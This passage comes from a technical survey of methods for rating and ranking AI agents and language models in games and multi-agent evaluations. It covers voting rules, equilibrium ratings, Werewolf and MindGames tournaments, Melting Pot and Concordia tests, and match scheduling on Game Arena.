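| Copeland, Kemeny–Young | Yes | No | No |
| Ranked pairs, Schulze | Yes | Yes | No |
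| Maximal lotteries | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No rule that always names a definite winner can have both the property in the second column and the one in the last. Maximal lotteries avoid this limit by returning a probability for each agent. The method builds a table of majority margins, where each entry is the number of voters who prefer one agent minus the number who prefer the other, and finds a Nash equilibrium of the game this table defines. In the example with five tasks, C has a margin of +1 over both A and B, so the lottery gives C probability 1.

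To get a full ranking, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues remove the winners and rerun the lottery on the remaining agents. On AgentBench, this placed GPT-4 first, followed by five models, each alone at its level. Two weaker models then shared a level, with probabilities of 0.56 and 0.43. On the Atari data, all nine voting methods they tried ranked Rainbow first. Adding the human and the random player barely changed the order of the original eight agents, whereas the same addition had made Nash averaging switch to different video games.

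In voting, copies are usually similar to the original, not identical. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) tests ranking methods by adding a clone of each of eight agents directly above or below the original in every task's ranking, then checking how well each method orders the original eight.

### Soft Condorcet Optimization

The Kemeny–Young rule looks for the ranking that disagrees with the votes on the fewest pairs. With 16 candidates there are about 21 trillion rankings to consider. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, approximate this search by giving each agent a rating θ. Every time a vote places a above b, the ratings incur a penalty of

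1 / (1 + e^((θ_a − θ_b)/τ))

The penalty is close to 0 if a has a much higher rating than b and close to 1 if a has a much lower one. τ sets how sharply the penalty changes between the two. A computer then adjusts the ratings in small steps to reduce the total penalty.

When Elo ratings contradict a result, the penalty keeps rising with the rating gap, so a few lopsided contradictions can outweigh many mild ones. Here the penalty levels off at 1, so the method roughly counts contradictions. Lanctot and colleagues prove that the ratings that minimize the total penalty put a Condorcet winner first, if there is one. In the example with five tasks, the method correctly ranks C first.

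The small steps do not always find the best ratings. On real voting data with up to 500 candidates, the method put the Condorcet winner first in 92% to 100% of cases, depending on the number of candidates, but with more than 500 it did so in only 56%. Where the exact Kemeny–Young ranking was available, the method's ranking disagreed with it on at most 4.3% of pairs on average.

The method is most useful when many pairs have never met. In simulated tournaments of 20 agents, it came closest to the true order when 59% or more of the pairs had no games. Lanctot and colleagues also tested it on 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player negotiation game, played by 52,958 people. In games not used to fit it, the method got an average of 8.1 of the 21 pairs in the finishing order wrong, compared with 8.34 for Elo and 10.5 for random guessing. The gain over Elo is small, but maximal lotteries could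 not handle that many players.

Soft Condorcet Optimization has no guarantee against the effects of copies, because the rule it approximates has none. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) ranks 16 game-playing algorithms by their α-Rank scores in each game and combines the rankings with Soft Condorcet Optimization. α-Rank scores also change when a copy joins, so variants of one algorithm among the 16 could affect the order of the others.

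### Lotteries that depend on the voters

Maximal lotteries are sensitive to who votes. Khalaf and colleagues give an example with three models and two groups of users. English speakers rank model 1 first, model 2 second and model 3 third. Spanish speakers have cyclic preferences, with model 1 beating 2, 2 beating 3 and 3 beating 1. Within each group, every margin is 0.6, which means an 80% win rate. If 45% of the votes come from English speakers, the lottery gives models 1 and 3 a probability of about 48% each and model 2 about 5%. If 55% do, it gives model 1 a probability of 100%.

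As an alternative, Khalaf and colleagues propose robust lotteries, which maximise the worst result over all groups and opponents. In this example, the robust lottery chooses model 1 two thirds of the time and model 2 one third. It wins at least 40% of comparisons in either group, whereas model 1 alone wins only 20% against model 3 among Spanish speakers. Robust lotteries are also unaffected by added variants that are worse than the original, such as old checkpoints.

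They applied both methods to votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), divided into four groups by prompt language. The maximal lottery put all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The robust lottery spread its probability over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4, and its win rate in its worst language group was higher than the maximal lottery's.

*Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, September 2026) goes further and finds a separate lottery for each context, such as a prompt or a type of user. Each voter compares only a few agents, so most of the margins for a given context are missing. The paper's method, NashEval, first estimates the missing margins with a model and corrects the model's errors using the comparisons that voters did make, with more weight on comparisons that were unlikely to appear.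 It then trains a network to produce the lottery directly from the context, which avoids solving a new game for each prompt.

NashEval was tested on ten language models answering 8,742 prompts from RouterBench, a benchmark for choosing which model should handle a prompt, and on five driving agents in 256 simulated settings. Three artificial judges supplied the preferences. The table shows exploitability, where lower is better, and the overlap between the predicted and true sets of winners, where 1 is a perfect match.

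| Method | RouterBench: exploitability | RouterBench: overlap | Driving: exploitability | Driving: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NashEval | 0.380 | 0.300 | 0.066 | 0.708 |
| Bradley–Terry ratings for each context, with a similar correction | 0.395 | 0.274 | 0.099 | 0.525 |
| One maximal lottery for all contexts | 0.423 | 0.246 | 0.105 | 0.505 |

NashEval clearly improved on the other methods for the driving agents, but its gains on RouterBench were small. Its exploitability there was 0.38, which means that the best opponent for each prompt would still win about 69% of comparisons. In a head-to-head comparison on RouterBench, a simpler Bradley–Terry model narrowly beat NashEval, by 0.014. In simulations with a single voter, whose preferences had no cycles, Bradley–Terry ratings did about as well as NashEval.

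### What each method gives up

| Method | Where it applies | Unaffected by copied players | Unaffected by copied tasks or prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average, Elo | Any set of pairings | No | No |
| Nash averaging | Two-player zero-sum games | Yes, if the equilibrium is unique | Yes, if the equilibrium is unique |
| Payoff ratings with maximum entropy | Any payoff table | Copies get equal ratings, but others may move | Not in general |
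| Deviation ratings | Any payoff table | Yes | Yes |
| Equilibrium ratings with affinity entropy | Any payoff table | Yes | Yes |
| Ranked pairs, Schulze, maximal lotteries | Any set of rankings | Yes | No |
| Kemeny–Young, Soft Condorcet Optimization | Any set of rankings | No | No |

Voting methods discard the size of each win, so they work on tasks with very different scales, and one weak opponent can't decide the order. For example, a vote by pairings would have placed Grok 4 lower in the Game Arena poker tournament. The drawback is that narrow wins on three tasks outweigh huge losses on two. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues accept that scores may contain useful information that their approach ignores. When scores already share a unit, such as money in poker, there seems to be little reason to discard them entirely.

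Equilibrium methods keep the margins but often leave the best players tied. This is right for a true cycle, since any order of rock, paper and scissors would be arbitrary. It is less satisfying when a weaker player joins the top group because of one unusual result, as GPT-3.5-turbo did. The tied players can still serve as a shortlist. Khalaf and colleagues adapt the lottery to find the best mixture of models within a budget for running costs, and Ma and colleagues suggest choosing among the winners by whatever else the user cares about.

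Researchers disagree most sharply about whether ratings should ignore copies of tasks. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues argue that a rating that ignores them gives the tester no way to make an important task count for more. Liu, Gemp and colleagues reply that protecting only against copied models is not enough when anyone can submit prompts, because one person could shift the ranking by sending the same prompt many times.

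Both views are right, but for different kinds of data. If a company rates models on a log of its own customers' requests, a thousand similar requests are evidence of what customers need, and counting them as one would hide that. On a public site, the same thousand may come from one person or from a fashion among users, so their number is poor evidence of how much the skill matters. Copied players don't raise this conflict, because a second copy of rock gives a tester no new information about paper.

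## How are players rated when there are teams, roles or more than two seats?

A third player can change how two others finish relative to each other. Suppose three people play rock-paper-scissors at once, and each adds up their results against the other two. One always throws rock, another always throws paper, and the third can throw anything.

| Third player throws | Rock player's total | Paper player's total | Third player's total |
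|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | −1 | +2 | −1 |
| Paper | −2 | +1 | +1 |
| Scissors | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Paper beats rock in every row, but the paper player finishes three points ahead in two rows and level in the last. A tester could still work from a table of pairs, because each player's total is the sum of two pairwise results. In Werewolf, however, a village's vote to exile someone gives no separate result between any two players, so the tester needs an entry for each line-up, meaning each combination of players in the seats.

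Teammates win or lose together, so their result does not show which of them earned it. Seats or roles can also have unequal chances of winning, and a player that often draws the better one will look stronger than it is.

### Dividing credit between partners

If one program fills every seat on a team, the team's average result can serve as the program's score. Mixed teams need a rule for dividing the credit. According to *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the standard rule is the Shapley value, which averages what a member adds to the team over every order in which the members could join.

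A player's Shapley value depends on its partners as well as its own play. Suppose two partners face an opponent who always throws rock, and the team scores 1 if at least one partner wins. If one partner throws paper and the other throws rock, the paper player adds 1 whether it joins first or second, and the rock player adds nothing, so their Shapley values are 1 and 0. If both throw paper, whoever joins first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each has a value of 1/2.

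The calculation needs a result for every team the members could form, which is 1,023 teams for a group of ten. Tešić and colleagues mention approximations that need fewer games. Some games, such as Werewolf, can't be played with only part of a team.

### The cost of counting line-ups

If a player may fill more than one seat, K players can fill N seats in K^N ways when it matters who sits where, as with the profiles in α-Rank. If it matters only who is at the table, the number falls to (K + N − 1)! / (N! × (K − 1)!). For example, 16 players can fill four seats in 65,536 ways by the first count and 3,876 by the second.

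| Seats | Ordered line-ups | Unordered line-ups | Games per unordered line-up in the study below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 256 | 136 | At least 100 |
| 3 | 4,096 | 816 | About 21 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 3,876 | 4 or 5 |

The last column comes from *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, in which a language model wrote new rules for tree search, a method that chooses a move by simulating many possible continuations. The researchers compared the algorithm from each of five independent runs with 15 established ones on 446 games, about 87% of which had two seats. For games with three or four seats, they aimed for about 17,100 plays of each game, seated the algorithms at random, and treated every ordering of the same players alike.

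This shortcut removes 94% of the line-ups in a four-seat game. It also hides whether an algorithm is strong in one seat and weak in another, because the table holds only an average over seats. Each line-up is played four or five times, which is very few. The study uses α-Rank with an unlimited selection intensity, which ignores margins, so chance will often decide which of two similar algorithms comes out ahead in a line-up. The two-player results are much more reliable.

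In a game with several seats, α-Rank scores whole line-ups. To score a single algorithm, the researchers add up the long-run shares of all the line-ups in which it occupies a given seat, then average these totals over the seats. In the concert game, the two matched outcomes each have a long-run share of about half, so Bach and Stravinsky would each score about 1/2.

Soft Condorcet Optimization then combines the rankings from all the games into one rating per algorithm. The table compares the new algorithms with PUCT, the search rule used in AlphaZero, when each had 50 milliseconds per move.

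| Set of games | Average rating of the new algorithms | Rating of PUCT | Games in which the new algorithm ranked above PUCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 used during the search for algorithms | 509.3 | 503.9 | 65% |
| 19 held back | 509.4 | 503.2 | 62% |
| 360 that a language model programmed from written rules | 509.0 | 499.4 | 70% |
| 17 with trained neural networks to guide the search | 508.9 | 508.1 | 53% |

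The ratings can range from 0 to 1,000, but all 16 algorithms fell between about 490 and 511, because once the method's penalty levels off, spreading the ratings further gains little. A five-point gap is therefore almost no guide to how often one algorithm outranks another, and the percentages are more useful. By percentage, the new algorithms were clearly ahead of PUCT on three of the sets and level with it on the fourth, where the margin of error included 50%.

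Each game counts as one vote, however many seats it has. Of the 360 machine-programmed games, 159 are card games, so success at cards counts for a lot in that set. The researchers did remove variants that differed only in name.

### Eight language models play Werewolf

Werewolf combines all of these difficulties. In the Game Arena version, described by Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, two of the eight players are werewolves and know each other's identity. The village is made up of a Seer, a Doctor and four plain Villagers. Each night the werewolves choose a victim, the Doctor protects one player and the Seer learns one player's role. Each day the survivors debate and vote to exile someone. The village wins by exiling both werewolves, and the werewolves win once they make up half of the survivors.

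The usual rules heavily favoured the village. The Seer could announce its role at once and the Doctor could then protect the Seer every night, leaving the werewolves with no good reply. To look for fairer rules, the researchers had one model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, play all eight seats in 500 games under each of four rule sets.

| Rules | Village's win rate |
|---|---|
| Standard | 73.4% |
| The Doctor may not protect itself | 72.4% |
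| In addition, a tied vote removes nobody, and the speaking and voting order is fixed | 60.6% |
| In addition, the Doctor may not protect the same player two nights running, and the order rotates | 56.7% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about four points, so the last step may have made little difference. The tie rule probably caused most of the change, although the order of speaking changed at the same time. The balance also depends on the model playing, since a model that lies better would win more often as a werewolf. A similar game in the MindGames competition (described below), with two mafia members among six players, favoured the mafia. One team reported that its agent won 88% to 96% of its games as mafia, while its win rate as a villager started at 16%.

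Under the final rules, players of equal skill would win 56.7% of their games on the village side and 43.3% as werewolves. Three quarters of the seats are on the village side, so the average player wins 53% of the time.

The main tournament had 31,472 games among eight models. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues rated them with the same kind of three-player game that Marris and colleagues used for LiveBench, but the third player picks a role instead of a task, and the payoffs come from win rates in that role. The ratings use the most even correlated equilibrium, because an equilibrium concentrated on one role would make them depend heavily on luck in that role. A model's rating is its average result against the pairs of rival and role in this equilibrium, and 0 is break-even.

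They also tried to make the ratings less sensitive to noise. They treat each win rate as a bell curve and calculate the chance that one model's draw is higher than the other's, instead of comparing the two rates directly. As they describe it, the curve's width is the spread of a single game's result, which does not shrink as games accumulate. A model that wins 60% of its games as Seer would have a 56% chance of drawing higher than one that wins 50%, whether each had played a hundred games or ten thousand. The method shrinks all differences but does little to separate reliable roles from unreliable ones.

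| Model | Equilibrium rating (95% interval) | Elo rating from pairwise votes (95% interval) | Models beaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | +0.10% (−0.01 to 0.21) | 151 (144 to 160) | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | −0.36% (−0.67 to −0.05) | 124 (116 to 132) | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.12% (−1.72 to −0.52) | 122 (115 to 130) | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.31% (−1.98 to −0.64) | 110 (103 to 119) | 4 |
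| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −3.67% (−4.33 to −3.01) | 96 (89 to 105) | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | −5.23% (−6.05 to −4.41) | 50 (43 to 59) | 2 |
| Grok 4 | −5.28% (−6.17 to −4.39) | 39 (33 to 48) | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini | −6.78% (−7.93 to −5.63) | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns come from a separate check. Whenever one model was on the winning side of a game and another on the losing side, the researchers counted a vote for the winner. For each pair of models, they then drew an arrow from the one with more votes to the one with fewer, which gives a tournament graph. The graph for the full set of games has no cycles, so each model beats every model below it, and the voting rule Ranked Pairs gives the same order as the other two methods. When the researchers resampled the 31,472 games with replacement, about one sample in twenty contained a cycle.

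The absence of cycles in this graph does not rule out cycles in particular matchups. Six other players influence every vote, and the vote totals combine games with many different teammates and roles, so a model that does badly against one rival as a werewolf could easily make up for it in other games.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also compared their ratings with group Elo, a version of Elo for teams, and OpenSkill, an open-source rating system for games with several players. All three ranked the models in similar orders. They prefer the equilibrium ratings because the intervals were tighter and separated the best models more clearly. That advantage is smaller against the Elo ratings in the table, where each column has three of seven pairs of neighbouring models with intervals that don't overlap.

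They also argue that traditional ratings confuse skill with the luck of the role, but that luck has little effect over this many games. Each model filled about 31,000 seats on average, so chance would typically shift its share of werewolf games by a quarter of a percentage point and its win rate by about 0.03 points. The stronger reason to split ratings by role is that plain Villagers hold half the seats, so their results make up half of any simple average. When ratings were split by role, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning lost ground as Seer, which suggests that they struggled to share what they knew without drawing suspicion. GPT-5 mini lost ground in every role.

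### Who earned the win?

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues tried three ways to credit individual models for a team's result. The first ranked pairs of models. One pair beats another if both of its members win a game that both members of the other pair lose. The 28 possible pairs came out too close to rank, and the researchers suggested missing data as one cause, because 368 of the 756 entries in their table were empty. But 336 of those entries had to be empty, because two pairs that share a model can never meet. Only 32 of the 420 possible comparisons were missing, so the pairs may simply be close in strength.

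A substitution index worked better. It measures the average change in a team's win rate when one model replaces another in a given role. (The printed formula has the opposite sign.) Unlike the Shapley value, it doesn't need results for incomplete teams. Putting Gemini 3 Pro Preview in any role improved the team, whichever model it replaced. Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.2 improved teams unless they replaced Gemini 3 Pro Preview, while GPT-5 mini and both Grok models were generally weak teammates.

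Attempts to score individual behaviour had little success. Survival of key roles was a poor measure because sacrificing the Seer can be the winning move. The share of successful votes was close to 100% for every model, because players tend to agree on a target during the debate and then vote with the group.

### MindGames: ratings that others can distort

*MINDGAMES* (Wang, Thöni and colleagues, 2026) reports on a NeurIPS 2025 competition in which 76 teams submitted 944 language-model agents. The games were Colonel Blotto for two players, a repeated prisoner's dilemma for three, the word game Codenames for two teams of two, and Secret Mafia, which is similar to Werewolf, for six.

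The organisers rated agents with TrueSkill, which describes an agent's skill as a bell curve. Every agent starts with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of about 8.3. An unexpected result moves the mean further than an expected one, and the curve narrows as the agent plays more. To predict a team game, TrueSkill adds up the members' skills. It uses no information about who contributed what, so a win raises every member's mean, and raises it most for the member whose rating is least certain.

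The first stage was an open online ladder that ran from July to October 2025. The organisers kept their own agents in the queue so that entrants always had someone to play, and some entrants raised their ratings by repeatedly beating the weak ones. For the final stage, the organisers reset all ratings, matched entrants mainly with each other, fixed the ratings of their own remaining agents and required more games. Wang and colleagues report that these changes reduced the incentive to farm ratings, though matches were sparse because few agents had qualified.

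A second distortion came from opponents' mistakes. In Secret Mafia, half of the final-stage games contained at least one invalid move. The top agent among the smaller models, from the team RLGaming, made errors in only 4 of its 130 games, but another player made one in 129 of them. Another player's error ended 61 of the games. If all 61 counted as wins for RLGaming, it won about 50% of its other games, compared with 73% overall. Games that ended this way lasted fewer than three turns on average, while a full game takes 8 to 12, so the ranking reflects skill at avoiding invalid moves more than skill at deception or deduction. Wang and colleagues suggest caution with any leaderboard where more than 30% of games contain errors and the typical failed game ends before the halfway point.

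TrueSkill ratings from different pools are also not comparable. RLGaming's larger-model and small-model agents played Secret Mafia in separate pools. The larger-model agent won 75% of its games, slightly more than the small-model agent, but its rating was 3.2, compared with 27.2 for the small-model agent.

Wang and colleagues released a frozen pool of reference agents so that people could test new agents without live opponents, though the competition itself used live opponents to the end. The pool has three agents for Blotto, the prisoner's dilemma and Codenames, and four for Secret Mafia, all chosen for high ratings and few errors. A new agent plays 198 games on a fixed schedule that balances seats and roles, and only its own rating changes. Developers can therefore compare results without playing each other's agents, and nobody can raise a rating by choosing weak opponents.

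The drawback is that the pool is very small. With 30 Blotto games, the win rate has a margin of error of 18 percentage points. The three Blotto opponents also wrote similar text for their moves, so they may share weaknesses and fail to expose those of a new agent. Secret Mafia has five distinct players, the new agent and its four opponents, but Wang and colleagues think stable ratings need more than 15. They advise readers to look at the error counts for that game before the rating.

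### When beating the others is the wrong target

In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who earns more also beats the opponent by more. In general-sum games, earning more can conflict with beating the opponent. For example, in the game Bach or Stravinsky, when both players choose Bach, the Stravinsky lover gets 2 points and the Bach lover gets 3. If rated on the difference between the scores, the Stravinsky lover would rather go to Stravinsky alone, which leaves both with 0.

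The prisoner's dilemma in MindGames has this flaw. In each round, every player decides whether to cooperate with or defect against each of the other two. Everyone scores well if all cooperate and badly if all defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gains most. At the end, the player or players with the highest total get +1 and the rest get −1. Three players who always cooperate tie and get +1 each, and so do three who always defect, so the final reward is the same for the best shared outcome and the worst. A player who finishes one point behind gets −1 even if everyone scored well. RLGaming reported that its trained agents ended up always defecting.

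Rating players by their own payoff removes this problem, but the ratings still depend on the choice of partners. A defector earns a lot among players who always cooperate and little among other defectors. The tester therefore has to decide which partners a cooperative player should be able to handle.

### Familiar players among strangers

Melting Pot, a set of tests for agents that learn by trial and error, was an early answer to this question. The protocol in *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) separates the rules of a simulated world, called the substrate, from the other players in it, called the background population. The players under test, called the focal population, get unlimited practice in the substrate but never meet the background players before the test.

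In resident mode, focal players outnumber background players, and in visitor mode they are outnumbered. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) gives examples from a cooking game with four cooks. In one resident test, three focal cooks work with a background cook who doesn't know their habits, which shows whether they can still work as a team. In one visitor test, a single focal cook joins three background cooks who each try to do every task alone. The focal cook has to notice that the others won't cooperate, then work alone too.

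The score is the average payoff of the focal players. They all come from the same submission, so the tester can rate the submission without dividing credit among them. The score excludes the background players' payoffs, so a focal group gains nothing by lowering them.

Twenty-three teams entered a later contest based on Melting Pot, with 51 unseen scenarios in the final phase. On each substrate, a score of 0 matched the worst baseline and 1 matched the best. Tešić and colleagues reanalysed the results with a statistical model that estimates each entry's abilities from its scores and the demands of each scenario. Some lower-scoring entries had stronger cooperative abilities than higher-scoring ones, and the top entries were more likely to score well where a scenario required no cooperation. The organisers had reported that the winner used hard-coded rules written for particular substrates.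 Keeping the partners secret did not prevent this, because entrants knew the substrates.

The Concordia contest, held at NeurIPS 2024, applied the design to language-model agents that interact in plain text. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes five settings, including haggling, choosing a pub with friends and collective action by workers. Entrants wrote only the code around a language model, such as its memory, so a team could not win by paying for a stronger model. They knew how the scoring worked but not which scenarios or partners the final evaluation would use.

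The background players follow recognisable human behaviour, such as stubbornness, naive generosity or cooperating only with those who cooperate. In resident mode, a cooperative minority tests whether the focal players' cooperation is stable, and an uncooperative minority tests whether that cooperation can resist exploitation. In visitor mode, a cooperative majority tests whether a lone newcomer can pick up the local customs. The designers first sort strategies into cooperative and uncooperative, then score an agent by how much of the group ends up cooperating. This avoids comparing welfare between players, but it depends on the designers' judgment of what counts as cooperation in each setting.

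To choose a winner, the organisers ranked the agents by Elo on the unseen scenarios, where the designers had chosen their partners, and then had the top five play one another. An agent that copes well with stubborn, unfamiliar partners could therefore lose the final to one that works better with the other finalists. Smith and colleagues found that some agents did moderately well at negotiation but struggled to persuade others or enforce a norm.

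## Which matches should be played, and how many?

Each entry in a payoff table requires matches, and matches between language models cost money. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of one 100-hand poker match on Game Arena at about $35. With dozens of models on the platform, testers have to choose carefully which ones play each other.

The match graph records those decisions. Each player is a point, a line joins two players who have met, and the line's weight is the number of matches between them. Unlike the response graph, the match graph does not show who won.

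### Why the players must be linked

Suppose two leagues never play each other. Elo predictions depend only on rating differences, so adding 500 points to everyone in one league doesn't change the prediction for any match that was played. The results therefore cannot show which league is stronger. One match between the leagues would link them, but the estimate of their relative strength would be very rough.

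*Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out that a connected match graph does not guarantee finite ratings. If rock, paper, scissors and a player who forfeits every round all play each other, the forfeiter never wins, so the fit keeps improving as its rating falls without limit. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, credit the exact condition to a 1957 paper by Ford. Finite and unique ratings exist if and only if a chain of wins leads from every player to every other. Without the forfeiter, rock, paper and scissors meet this condition because their wins form a cycle.

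Game Arena's scheduling software penalizes extreme ratings, which lets it assign ratings to players even when their groups have never played each other. The rating gap between such groups then comes from the penalty rather than from any match result.

### What an indirect result is worth

Two players can be compared without meeting if they share opponents. Han and colleagues analyse this by treating the match graph as an electrical network, in which every match is a wire with a resistance of 1. Forty matches between two players are forty parallel wires, with a combined resistance of 1/40. Paths through other players lower the resistance further. Up to a constant, the error in the estimated gap between two players is at most

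√(R × log n) + (log n)² / λ

where R is the resistance between them, n is the number of players, and λ measures how well the whole graph holds together. The bound requires a well-connected graph and a limited spread of strength.

The next table gives R for some simple graphs with 40 matches on every line, and the number of direct matches that would be equally informative. The last column is the standard error of the gap between two evenly matched players.

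| Match graph | Equivalent direct matches | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Two players meet only each other | 40 | 55 points |
| Both play only one shared opponent | 20 | 78 points |
| Both play the same three opponents | 60 | 45 points |
| Round-robin of 10 players | 200 | 25 points |
| Round-robin of 50 players | 1,000 | 11 points |

In a full round-robin, most of the evidence about any pair of players comes from their matches against other players. That evidence is valid only if the Elo formula describes all the players. For example, in a version of rock-paper-scissors where each throw wins 90% of the time against the one it normally beats, a tester might use one throw as a fixed anchor, rated 0, and play the other two only against it.

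| Schedule | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock is the anchor | 0 | +382 | −382 |
| Paper is the anchor | −382 | 0 | +382 |
| Scissors is the anchor | +382 | −382 | 0 |
| Full round-robin | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each anchor produces a different winner. With rock as the anchor, paper finishes 764 points above scissors, although scissors beats paper nine times in ten. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) prove in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* that whenever rating gaps don't add up, at least two schedules lead to different final ratings for the same players. Any fixed schedule that links all the players leads to a single set of final ratings. If the schedule depends on the current ratings, as it usually does in online matchmaking, the ratings may never settle.

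### Round-robins, anchors and adaptive schedules

A round-robin of n players has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the number of players roughly quadruples the number of matches. With a fixed set of anchor players, each new player needs the same number of matches. An adaptive schedule starts like a round-robin and drops pairs whose order is already clear. The last column below comes from simulated tournaments by Plomecka and colleagues, with a cap of 40 matches per pair.

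| Players | Round-robin, 40 per pair | Three anchors, 40 matches against each | Adaptive schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,800 | 1,200 | 691 |
| 20 | 7,600 | 2,400 | 2,391 |
| 30 | 17,400 | 3,600 | 4,969 |
| 40 | 31,200 | 4,800 | 7,820 |
| 50 | 49,000 | 6,000 | 11,625 |

Anchors save the most matches when there are many players, but accuracy stays at the level the earlier table gives for 60 matches, however many players join. A badly chosen anchor wastes matches because lopsided pairings give little information. A player who never beats any anchor gets no finite rating.

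### How many matches does a ranking need?

Even a complete round-robin leaves sampling error, and α-Rank is exposed to it because it depends on the direction of every arrow in the response graph. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information*, by Rowland and colleagues, gives the first guarantees. With an unlimited selection intensity, all arrows are correct with probability at least 1 − δ if each combination of strategies gets more than

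8 × M² × ln(2SK/δ) / Δ²

matches. Payoffs lie between −M and M, S is the number of combinations, K is the number of seats, and Δ is the smallest difference between two payoffs that an arrow compares. In rock-paper-scissors, M = 1, S = 9, K = 2 and Δ = 1, so 53 matches per combination are enough for 95% confidence. If the smallest difference were 0.1, which is what separates winning 55% from winning 50% against the same opponent, the number would rise to about 5,300.

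The guarantee for a finite selection intensity is much weaker. For rock-paper-scissors with 50 copies per group and α = 0.1, the formula requires more than 10^30 matches per combination. In experiments on simulated football and three-player Kuhn poker, about 1,000 were enough for reasonably accurate scores. The formula shows that accurate scores are possible, but it is too loose to help plan a tournament.

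The Elo guarantee in the paper's appendix is also conservative. For ten players, it requires about 1,520 matches per pair for 95% confidence that every player's predicted total score against the field is within half a win of its correct value.

Nobody knows Δ in advance, so Rowland and colleagues propose an algorithm, ResponseGraphUCB, that finds out which comparisons are hard while it plays:

1. List every pair of strategy combinations that an arrow of the response graph compares.
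2. Choose a combination that appears in an unsettled pair, play one match, and update its average payoff and confidence interval.
3. Remove a pair from the list once its two intervals no longer overlap.
4. Stop when the list is empty, then run α-Rank on the averages.

The resulting graph is provably correct with the chosen probability, assuming there are no exact ties. If two values tie, their intervals may never separate, and the algorithm could run forever. This can happen when the pool contains copies of a player, such as a second rock in rock-paper-scissors.

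Close results cause problems long before that. The football data had ten agents and 900 comparisons, and the stricter versions of the algorithm used their whole budget of 100,000 matches. When the error tolerance was very low, they used most of those matches on a few difficult pairs and left many other arrows wrong, so demanding more certainty produced a worse graph. On random test games, a version with looser intervals needed roughly a tenth as many matches and still made few errors.

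The algorithm also plays matches to determine arrows that cannot affect the ranking. If two forfeiters join rock, paper and scissors, it does not matter which of them is better, because α-Rank gives both a score of zero. *Estimating α-Rank by Maximizing Information Gain* (2021) criticises ResponseGraphUCB for ignoring how a match's result would affect the α-Rank scores, and instead chooses the match whose result is most likely to change them.

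### Comparing methods on the same budget

*Active Evaluation of General Agents*, published in January 2026, compares ranking methods that choose which matches to play. In every round, a method picks a task and two agents, sees their scores, and outputs a ranking of all the agents. Its error reflects both naming the wrong agents among the top k and putting the top k in the wrong order. Averaging this error over all 10,000 rounds rewards methods that get close to the right order early.

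The first experiment used artificial data with eight agents and 50 tasks, where the agents' ranking on each task is a scrambled version of a known true order. The second simulated matches from the published averages and spreads of eight agents on 57 Atari games. The table shows the average error for the top three agents.

| Method | Artificial tasks, lightly scrambled | Artificial tasks, heavily scrambled | Atari |
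|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.242 |
| Elo, refitted to all results | 0.009 | 0.050 | 0.033 |
| Soft Condorcet Optimization | 0.012 | 0.063 | 0.019 |
| Representative subset of tasks | 0.009 | 0.037 | 0.045 |

Averaging the scores was narrowly the best method on the lightly scrambled tasks but failed on Atari, where a few games with unusual scores can dominate an average. Elo was never far behind the best method. Nash averaging was the worst on the artificial data because its equilibrium again favoured tasks that can be atypical.

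Soft Condorcet Optimization had the lowest error on Atari, but its lead over Elo is weaker evidence than it appears. Atari has no known true ranking, so the researchers measured error against the Kemeny–Young ranking computed from the 57 games, which Soft Condorcet Optimization was designed to approximate.

The contest is also weaker evidence about how to choose matches than its setup suggests, because most methods picked agents and tasks at random and differed only in how they processed the results. The method in the last row gives the clearest sign that the choice matters. It keeps re-estimating how each task ranks the agents, and samples mostly from a small set of tasks that represents the rest. It had the lowest error when the rankings differed most across tasks.

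### Game Arena's scheduler

Plomecka and colleagues describe a scheduler that has run on Game Arena with real models. It handles each game separately and starts with a target number of matches, T, for each pair in each seating order. T is 20 in most games, 40 in Four in a Row and Bargaining, and 100 in poker. About every four minutes, the scheduler does the following:

1. It fits Bradley–Terry ratings to all finished matches of the game.
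2. For each pair that has met, it divides the rating gap by its standard error and converts the result into a confidence, q, that the order of the two is right. A gap of 0 gives q = 0.5, and a gap of about two standard errors gives q = 0.98.
3. If q is above 0.95, it computes x = 20 × (q − 0.95) and cuts the target to T × (1 − x³), rounded down.
4. It requests more matches for every pair that is still below its target.

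For q = 0.98, x is 0.6 and x³ is 0.216, so a target of 100 matches falls to 78. A pair that has already played 60 matches gets 18 more.

| Confidence in the order | 0.95 or less | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches left of 100 | 100 | 99 | 93 | 78 | 48 | 0 |

Because of the cube, the target barely changes until the order is nearly certain. If later results lower the confidence, the target rises again. A newcomer starts with the full target against every opponent.

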